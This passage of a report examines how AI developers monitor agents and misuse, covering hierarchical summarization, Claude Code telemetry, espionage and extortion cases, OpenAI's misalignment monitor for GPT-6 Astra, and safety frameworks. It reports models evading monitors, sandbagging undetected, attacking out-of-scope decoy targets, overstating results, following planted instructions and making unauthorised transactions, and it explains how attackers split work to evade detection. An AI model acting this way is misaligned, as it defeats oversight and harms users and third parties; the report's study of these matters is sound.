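2. A model takes in hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

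Suppose an account makes 400 requests averaging 50,000 tokens each. The total is 20 million tokens, far too many for one prompt. Summarising each request in 300 tokens reduces the total to 120,000, which does fit, and the second stage can then detect that the account has done nothing but click on adverts.

The report also assigned the account's activity to a harm tier, which determined whether a person reviewed it. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that the activity looked harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others, which kept them from relying on a few unrepresentative examples.

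Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98 percent complete enough. These high scores don't measure how much misuse the system caught. Sumers and colleagues also checked the harm ratings for precision (the share of flagged users who were misusing the model) and recall (the share of misusers who were flagged), but published neither figure. Recall would be hard to establish anyway, because reviewers who never open harmless-looking reports can't discover what those reports missed.

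Apart from tests of the safeguards by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system also flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which its instructions hadn't mentioned. This is better evidence for the method than the accuracy scores, since a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms could easily have missed them.

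This monitoring depended little on a first-party interface. The builder's code performed the clicks, and Anthropic had the screenshots because that code had to send them to the model. Anthropic's standard computer-use tool made the relevant traffic easier to find, but the two-stage method would also work on AutoGPT's traffic. The method requires Anthropic to examine requests together and to know which ones came from the same user. A click farm that spread its work over many accounts could produce many reports that each look unremarkable.

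Anthropic's other summarising system, Clio, covers more users in less depth. It summarises interactions and groups similar ones into clusters, so that staff can see how people use Claude overall. Only Anthropic's Safeguards team uses hierarchical summarization, which examines one user closely.

### Claude Code sessions and API tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most direct comparison available between a developer's own agent and its customers' agents. It covers usage of Claude Code and the public API from late 2025 to early 2026.

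In Claude Code, Anthropic could link a user's requests and follow a session from start to finish. On the API it had "no reliable way" to do this, so it analysed tool calls one at a time.

| | Claude Code | Public API |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Turns and whole sessions | Single tool calls, with the text around them |
| Main sample | 500,000 interactive sessions | 998,481 tool calls |
| Coverage | One product, overwhelmingly software work | Thousands of customers, with nearly half of the calls in software |
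| What Anthropic could measure | Working time, approvals, interruptions, changes with experience | Kind of task, apparent safeguards, estimated risk and autonomy |
| What it could not reconstruct | How agents behave in other products | Which calls belonged to the same job |

A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic acknowledged that duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

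Anthropic could also compare new users with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving each action about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. The data don't show whether those users were watching closely and saw no problem or weren't watching at all.

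Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than humans interrupted it. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic had Claude assess each tool call made through its API in context, including the system prompt and the preceding conversation. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gave the example of sending an email to a customer.

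The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there wasn't one. For instance, a message that an agent is moderating contains human writing, but its author isn't supervising the agent. Anthropic could also miss some human involvement, since a builder's employees may review an agent's work in a system Anthropic never sees. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, appearing in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex.

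The share of irreversible actions is easy to misread because it counts calls rather than jobs. In the cardboard-box job, only one call in five is irreversible, but every job includes that call, which sends an email. If agents averaged 20 calls per job, with at most one irreversible call in each, 0.8 percent of calls would mean 16 percent of jobs included an irreversible action. Anthropic can't do this conversion for its API customers because it doesn't know where one job ends and the next begins.

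This limit exists because Anthropic had no dependable way to link requests, even though the last request in the box job contains the whole history. In principle, a developer could match requests that open with the same text, but this would fail if a scaffold shortened its history or divided the work among subagents. Anthropic called for research on linking requests without compromising privacy.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high on both. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests. To protect customers' privacy, its system also leaves out any group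 with too few customers, so the study can describe common uses of agents but would miss a dangerous use by a single customer.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic's follow-up in June 2026, better shows what a developer gains from writing the agent's software. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions.

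Anthropic got these results by having a model classify the transcripts. It then compared the labels for the type of work with telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code records automatically, which includes whether a session added or deleted lines of code. In more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the telemetry showed code changes. Anthropic gets no such independent record from an API customer's scaffold, so it has to rely on what the scaffold puts in the prompt.

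Even so, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone later used the code. The follow-up also left out non-interactive sessions, in which no person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity, and agents are most likely to be working alone in them.

The measurements of turn length, approvals, interruptions and user experience depended on Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. The task types, safeguards and risk scores came from API traffic, which Anthropic would have received from any scaffold. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it had written the scaffold and could identify which requests went together. Hosting the tools doesn't explain this access, since Claude Code's commands ordinarily run on the user's computer.

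### How Anthropic found misuse

Anthropic published three reports on misuse in 2025. One of them, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), describes the company's investigations as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. The investigators searched large volumes of conversations with Clio and hierarchical summarization, and also used classifiers that check requests and replies.

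Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from August, gives more detail about how cases came to light, and a November report covers a single espionage campaign. The main cases show large differences in how early Anthropic acted:

| Case | Product | How Anthropic found or investigated it | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political influence service | Unspecified | Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers | Over 100 fake accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones |
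| Data theft and extortion | Claude Code | Ad hoc search by investigators | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month |
| Campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Unspecified | Ad hoc search by investigators | Nine months of activity |
| Malware developer | Claude.ai, API and Claude Code | Clio | Samples reached a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code |
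| North Korean fake job interviews | Accounts only | Automated checks at sign-up | No prompts |
| State-backed espionage | Claude Code | Sustained activity triggered detection | Roughly 30 targets, with a handful of successful intrusions |

The influence service shows that a model can control an operation without hosted tools. Its operator ran fake accounts on X and Facebook, gave each one a political personality, and had Claude decide whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Each decision could pass for ordinary social media work. Anthropic could learn about the operation from the prompts because the operator had to describe the accounts and posts for Claude to choose.

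In the extortion case, one person used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and work out how much money to demand, which in some cases was more than $500,000. The attacker kept standing instructions, including a false explanation of the work's purpose, in a file that Claude Code loaded as context for every interaction. Anthropic could have seen the same text just as easily in the system message of an open-source scaffold. Although Anthropic had the text, its investigators still had to search for the case. Afterwards it began building a classifier for this kind of activity and another detection method, so that its routine enforcement would catch similar cases.

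The nine-month campaign in Vietnam is the clearest example of late detection. The actor used Claude in nearly every phase of its attacks and appears to have compromised telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic evidently received the actor's requests for months without noticing the attacks. This campaign, too, was found through ad hoc searching, and Anthropic added detection systems later.

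By contrast, Anthropic stopped the North Korean group before it could use Claude. Automated checks banned two of its four new accounts, and the group abandoned the rest. Those accounts used internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to the group. Outside information also helped in other cases. A tip from an independent researcher led Anthropic to a Telegram bot for romance scams, which offered Claude alongside other companies' models. Public reporting helped Anthropic find North Koreans who were using Claude to hold remote jobs under false identities.

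### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group built a scaffold around Claude Code and connected it to hacking tools through MCP servers. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

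The operators misrepresented the purpose of the work, and their scaffold divided it into tasks that each looked legitimate. Click farms pose the same problem, with much lower stakes. The sustained activity eventually led to detection, but only after the group had launched its campaign. Anthropic gave no start date, so the length of the delay is unknown. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, and made the case public in November.

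As evidence that Claude was acting largely by itself, Anthropic cited a request rate that reached several per second and the large amount of data going into the model compared with the text coming out. A developer can measure both on any API traffic. The content of the sessions was less reliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anyone who took its messages at face value would have counted break-ins that never happened. Anthropic's investigators could validate only a handful of break-ins.

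Claude Code may have made the investigation easier by keeping each session's requests together, though Anthropic didn't say so. It could not have shown the whole campaign in one place, because the attackers' own scaffold tracked the state of each attack and combined results from several sessions. To understand the operation, Anthropic had to connect sessions and accounts, as it would have for an attack through the ordinary API.

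*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80 percent had misused Claude Code. The share among all such accounts may be different, because the researchers chose accounts with enough recorded detail to match against a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and Claude Code sessions may supply more detail. Attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

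The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques (the median was 16), about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attributed its score to the way it chained those techniques with little human involvement. A monitor that rated each request separately, or counted techniques, would have missed what made this group unusual. This supports the case for linking requests into sessions, whichever company wrote the scaffold. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect autonomous work over several steps and the use of MCP tools in attacks.

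Attackers have since become less dependent on Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 had adopted the espionage group's methods, and public software now reproduces much of the same scaffolding. In one case, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

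### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

Anthropic's threat reports are about people who misuse a model. OpenAI introduced misalignment monitoring with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to look for agents that act outside their users' instructions, such as by sending confidential files somewhere without permission or deleting records unasked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the system examines the agent's reasoning and actions together with the conversation's inputs and outputs. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. What it can do through the API depends on how the builder's requests preserve the conversation, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for builders, sets out:

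| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes, and the builder can receive alerts | No |
| Chat Completions | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

Persisted reasoning carries the model's reasoning over from one call to the next, and a WebSocket is a connection that stays open for several requests. Like compaction, they give OpenAI a way to recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation. Without them, the system can still check a request, but it can't join it to the others or block the next one. Anthropic ran into the same gap when it studied its API customers. (OpenAI's help page, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, is less clear, because it mentions only requests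 in the table's top row as monitored.)

OpenAI excluded Chat Completions from the monitoring because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Tool calling with Astra requires the Responses API, so OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) can describe the monitoring as covering "all tool-using inference" outside the company. But a builder could describe tools in an ordinary Chat Completions prompt and parse the model's text for commands, as LangChain did in 2022. The monitoring would not cover the actions of an agent built this way.

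Because the monitoring is asynchronous, an agent may finish a harmful action before the check is complete, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. OpenAI therefore still advises builders to keep human approval for consequential actions.

When the builder's own code runs the tools, stopping an agent also requires the builder's cooperation. OpenAI returns an error to the builder's program, which has to recognise it, cancel any waiting actions and not retry. If the program has already queued ten deletions, OpenAI's refusal to run the model won't cancel them. An alert can confirm that OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't prove the agent stopped. Builders can't use the API to resume a conversation that the system has ended.

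A flag also doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. OpenAI tells builders to compare the agent's actions with what the user wanted, but the alert may not include an explanation of the concern, particularly for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Those customers need their own records to find out what happened.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, so the card explains how the monitoring works but has no results yet from customers' agents. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging about the model, but it doesn't show what fraction of bad actions the monitor catches, or how often it catches them in time.

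OpenAI has separate checks that can act before a reply reaches the user. To prevent misuse, a fast classifier picks out conversations on biological, chemical and cyber subjects, and a second model decides whether to block the reply. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier examines patterns inside the model as it writes. If it detects signs of harmful content, the system holds back the text until a further check finishes. These safeguards work because OpenAI runs the model, regardless of who wrote the agent's scaffold.

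Monitoring for misalignment depends more on the interface. OpenAI could check prompts and tool requests from any scaffold, and the model's reasoning is already on its servers. But it needs the Responses API's continuity features, though not its hosted tools, to follow a conversation and stop it.

Agents' written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI hadn't seen Astra hide messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and found it less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. But a monitoring system with a complete record of an agent's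 session can still miss the agent's intentions if the model leaves them out of its reasoning.

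## What safety frameworks assess when a company sells agent tools

Developers use their safety frameworks to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and which safeguards it needs. The frameworks cover far fewer kinds of harm than usage monitoring, which deals with agents that are already running.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could make such harm more likely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a "High" threshold marks a significant increase in an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold marks a new kind of danger. Nothing the cardboard-box agent could do wrong comes near the scale of severe harm, and neither does the extortion campaign that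 a criminal ran with Claude Code.

A company can monitor traffic for harms that its safety framework does not cover. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, but said it would keep investigating influence operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and the political influence service it uncovered fell under the usage policy.

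A developer can test whether a model is able to plan a cyberattack before any customer tries it. The result still holds when a customer runs the attack tools on a private machine and sends back very little text.

### The policies in force in late 2026

How fully a safety framework covers agents depends on whether the company tests its models with tools, whether a new agent product calls for an assessment, and whether evidence from real use affects later decisions. The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to address laws in California and the European Union, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, from July 2026.

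| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with tools and a strong scaffold | Yes, with "the best presently-available scaffolds" | Requires evaluations, with no rule about scaffolds |
| Assessment when an agent product launches | If it is a "substantial increase in the capability frontier" or makes earlier reports inapplicable | Not for that reason alone; the triggers are more capable models and a regular schedule |
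| Use of evidence from deployment | "Reasonable evidence" that safeguards are failing leads to a review | Can enter through a risk report every three to six months |

### Testing a model with tools

OpenAI tries to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could, so its testers use the highest settings, strong scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. A model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it uses tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons include whether a model can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online.

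OpenAI (2023) called the first version of the framework "a living document", and OpenAI's change log lists the fuller account of elicitation among the changes in version 2. The first version tracked "model autonomy" as one category. In 2025 OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of subjects for further research. An agent therefore doesn't cross a threshold just because it can work alone for days. But if the model is also rated High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

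Anthropic moved from specific testing rules to general ones. Its first policy, from September 2023, included rules such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from real adversaries, because new research can make a specific method outdated. Version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to publish evidence about each covered model's capabilities and behaviour. Anthropic can meet that requirement with excellent or mediocre scaffolds, so readers have to check each report to see which it used.

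### What triggers an assessment

The early frameworks timed tests largely by how much a model had improved. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after three months of improvements made since training. Anthropic later extended the three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of fine-tuning.

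None of those rules made the launch of an agent product a reason to test. OpenAI's current version comes closer, because it applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. OpenAI's examples include agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do and "significant new features" on an existing model. A new feature counts only if it undermines the Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, or the Safeguards Report, which covers the protections against it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

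OpenAI's hosted shell would be a good test of this wording. If OpenAI's testers had already given the model a command line and internet access, the Capabilities Report would still be valid, but the Safeguards Report might not be, because some of the shell's output never reaches the model's context.

Under its safety framework, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This includes, at a minimum, any model it deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Selling customers a new library or hosted service for an existing Claude model does not require a separate analysis. The regular report does cover the risks of Anthropic's "models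 and actions", so Anthropic could discuss an agent product there if it thought the product mattered.

OpenAI's most recent additions also tie safety checks to stages of a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Companies have good reason to check models at these points, since a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it. But an API that gives an old model new capabilities would not trigger any of these checks.

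### The computer-use tool and the Agents SDK

In at least one case, OpenAI did more testing because an API extended what an existing agent could reach. In January 2025 it had launched Operator, its first agent, which Kolt describes as typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser much as a person would. OpenAI had tested the underlying model for misuse, errors and frontier risks. In March it offered that model to builders as the computer-use tool.

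OpenAI reported that it ran additional safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) because the API extended Operator's abilities to local operating systems. It also added checks for prompt injection, confirmation prompts for sensitive tasks, tools for isolating the machine, and better detection of policy violations. At first, only selected builders in its higher usage tiers could use the tool.

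A mistaken click in a browser might submit a form, but on an office computer it might delete the accounts or change a security setting. Browser tests alone would have revealed little about those mistakes. Five weeks later, OpenAI's revised framework listed significant new features as a possible reason for an assessment. The computer-use tool fits that description well, although OpenAI didn't say that the framework in force in March required the extra work.

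In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced the Agents SDK and reported no safety evaluation of it, though it may have assessed the library without publishing the results. The first Preparedness Framework can't have governed the launch of the Assistants API, because OpenAI published the framework six weeks after it released the API.

Treating the SDK more lightly than computer use is defensible. Builders could already run loops and pass work between agents with LangChain or their own code, so the SDK made agents easier to build without giving the model a new kind of action. Computer use, by contrast, let the model operate software that had no API. OpenAI was right to choose computer use if its testers had time for only one of the two.

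The defence works less well for safeguards than for capabilities. OpenAI says it can cite usage monitoring to argue that a release is safe, provided that monitors catch malicious users before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale". That argument depends on what OpenAI can see through the interface. A way of running agents that adds nothing to a model's abilities can still weaken the argument if OpenAI can't monitor those agents as closely. For example, OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for GPT-6 Astra covers the Responses API but not Chat Completions.

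### How monitoring figured in the release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It had confirmed the rating by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), and it released the model on 3 September.

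Strong elicitation in these tests involved expert-led assessments and access that ordinary customers don't get. In the expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. On an internal benchmark of 20 recent flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript, it also found and exploited two others that nobody had reported. OpenAI ran the benchmark with the access it reserves for approved security work.

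The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. It considered two ways the model could cause severe harm: an attacker could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions without any malicious user. OpenAI relied first on training the model to respect limits to prevent unauthorised actions. It also wanted safeguards that could quickly detect and contain such actions, as "a second layer of defense". Misalignment monitoring was part of that layer. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together were sufficient for release.

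Monitoring of tool use therefore counted in the decision, but as a backup to alignment, which OpenAI calls its "primary lever" in the system card. The framework lists monitoring as one of several arguments a company could make about a misaligned model, alongside evidence that the model follows instructions or lacks the access to do harm. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to extract forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't report what share of unauthorised actions the monitor catches. Outsiders can't tell from this how much the monitor reduced the risk, or whether OpenAI would have released Astra without it.

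### Where the evidence from deployment came from

OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the external safeguards, and it based the customers' monitoring system on the one it runs for its own staff. An incident in its own testing also influenced the safeguards. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring.

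OpenAI then based a test on the incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second reward in the surrounding test software, which an agent could get only by attacking something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cyber safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually hard exercises, so it is limited evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

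OpenAI also drew on customers' use, building its evaluations of harmful agent requests from conversations representative of difficult cases in production. Evidence from use can therefore change what a company tests. In Astra's case, though, the most consequential evidence came from agents that OpenAI was running itself, which it could observe without selling an agent API.

Anthropic has a more regular procedure. In each risk report, it must describe the safeguards in place, how well they work and what has changed since the last report, then explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic also uses its investigations of malicious users to keep checking whether people can get round its protections against biological and chemical weapons.

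How Anthropic would respond to a worrying finding about customers' agents is less certain than it once was. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but such a finding now leads to a judgement by executives, and only in some circumstances to a delay that Anthropic has promised in advance.

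Anthropic's analysis of misaligned models also concentrates on the company's internal use of them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use, and a long appendix describes how the company monitors internal use. A model that helps train its successor has opportunities for sabotage that an agent making purchases for a customer lacks. Seeing more of what customers' agents do would change Anthropic's assessment of this risk only a little.

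### Would one strong scaffold cover every agent?

If a company has tested a model thoroughly, it can argue that it has no need to assess every API, library and tool it later sells. The argument runs as follows:

1. What an agent can do depends on its model, its tools and its scaffold.
2. The developer tests the model without refusals, using the best tools and scaffold available.
3. A customer who has the same model and no better equipment can't build a more capable agent.
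4. If the tested agent stays below a threshold, so do all the customers' agents.

Much of this argument is sound. Developers can't inspect thousands of scaffolds, and they don't have to show that a three-tool agent for buying boxes is worse at hacking than one that security experts built for hacking. It also applies to open scaffolds, which the developer may never see.

The third step depends on nobody finding better tools or scaffolds later. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. A builder can connect a model to a new MCP server the day after its evaluation ends. OpenAI says it follows new techniques and repeats its tests when necessary. A safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold would also leave room for improvement. But Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure partly because the science of evaluation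 wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

Attacks that combine models from different companies are harder to deal with. When OpenAI judges its safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is reasonable if another company's model could carry out the whole attack, since OpenAI's would then add little. It doesn't address attacks in which each model supplies something the other lacks, and neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires a company to test its model together with a competitor's.

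Several copies of a model can also behave differently from a single copy. OpenAI has begun to test this by giving an agent a browsing task and letting it find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements don't cover agents communicating with each other while working for the same user in the same Codex scaffold, behavior its staff had noticed in internal testing. The Codex scaffold also runs customers' agents in the Agents API.

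### What customers allow their agents to do

A developer can estimate in advance how well a model writes emails, but not whether a customer will let the agent send them, from which account, or with how much money at stake. OpenAI's tests of Astra in simulated workplaces show how much such arrangements can matter. The tasks involved email, web browsing, sales software and similar applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which told the model when to stop and ask the user.

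| Unintended outcome, percent | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, but comparing them is still informative. A few paragraphs of instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, and a builder who writes a separate scaffold can leave those instructions out. Astra depended on them much less. Better alignment in the model can therefore make up for some of what a careless builder omits, which supports testing the model first. Permissions still matter because, even with the policy in place,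 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3 percent, and how much those cost depends on the spending limit the customer has set.

Planted instructions, known as prompt injections, raise the same problem. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra, down from 27.0 percent for Sol. The harm from a successful attack still depends on whether the customer lets the agent spend money.

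OpenAI's framework allows the company to argue, among other things, that a misaligned model can't do harm because the system's design denies it the access it would need. OpenAI can make that argument about a sandbox it runs, but it has much less basis for doing so about a customer's scaffold, where the customer decides what the agent can reach.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI distinguished the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds and runs a system with it, and the user who sets the agent's task. One company can fill more than one of these roles. They wanted the deployer or the user to assess whether an agent suits its intended job, and at least one person or organisation to be accountable for any uncompensated direct harm. A hosted service makes OpenAI responsible for more of the system, but the deployer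 still decides whether the agent is allowed to spend money.

Public safety documentation also usually starts with the model, even for a developer's own agent. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue on an MIT website, records what companies disclose about their agents. For the risks Anthropic evaluated, its internal results and outside red teaming, the index's *Claude Code* entry refers readers to the system card for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, although users can run Claude Code with any Claude model. The entry separately describes the product's own protections. Claude Code starts with read-only access, asks for approval before it edits files or runs commands, and can confine commands to a sandbox. Users can relax some of these protections by having actions approved automatically.

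Defenders of model testing can argue that frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and that few customers have permissions dangerous enough to cause one. This is plainly true of a box manufacturer, but it is less reassuring when the customer is a power company or a government department. One threshold in Anthropic's policy reflects this concern. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with some ability to act alone and to deceive. Anthropic expects such systems to be in use first at AI companies themselves, and later at governments and other high-stakes users. It can test a model for deception before release, but it can only learn that a customer has given the model that kind of access if the customer says so or if Anthropic works it out from how the customer uses Claude.

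## How much agent activity moved onto the developers' own interfaces

A model developer gets a fuller view of an agent only if the agent's builder uses an interface that gives the developer that view. There is no public figure for the share of agent activity that runs through first-party interfaces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each work out part of the answer from their own traffic, but they couldn't count agents that never call their models. The public evidence is a few company milestones, some surveys and interviews, and studies of code.

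### Milestones, surveys and download counts

When OpenAI released the Responses API in March 2025, it described Chat Completions as its "most widely adopted API". Ten weeks later, it reported that hundreds of thousands of developers had used the Responses API to process trillions of tokens. That is fast growth, but the developer count includes anyone who tried the API once, and OpenAI gave no matching figure for Chat Completions. Not every request comes from an agent, because developers can also use the Responses API to ask a single question with no tools.

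Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 programmers and other professionals from late April 2026. It asked which agent frameworks they had used, but the article's text and the written descriptions of its charts give different results:

| Framework | Have used, article text | Have used, chart description |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 22% | 26% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 14% | 27% |
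| LangGraph, from LangChain's company | 14% | 19% |
| OpenClaw, an outside agent program | 17% | 19% |
| CrewAI | Not given | 12% |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Not given | 11% |

LangChain leads OpenAI's kit by eight points in one version and trails it by one in the other. The article doesn't explain the difference, so it is uncertain which is ahead. OpenAI's kit had not displaced LangChain in either version.

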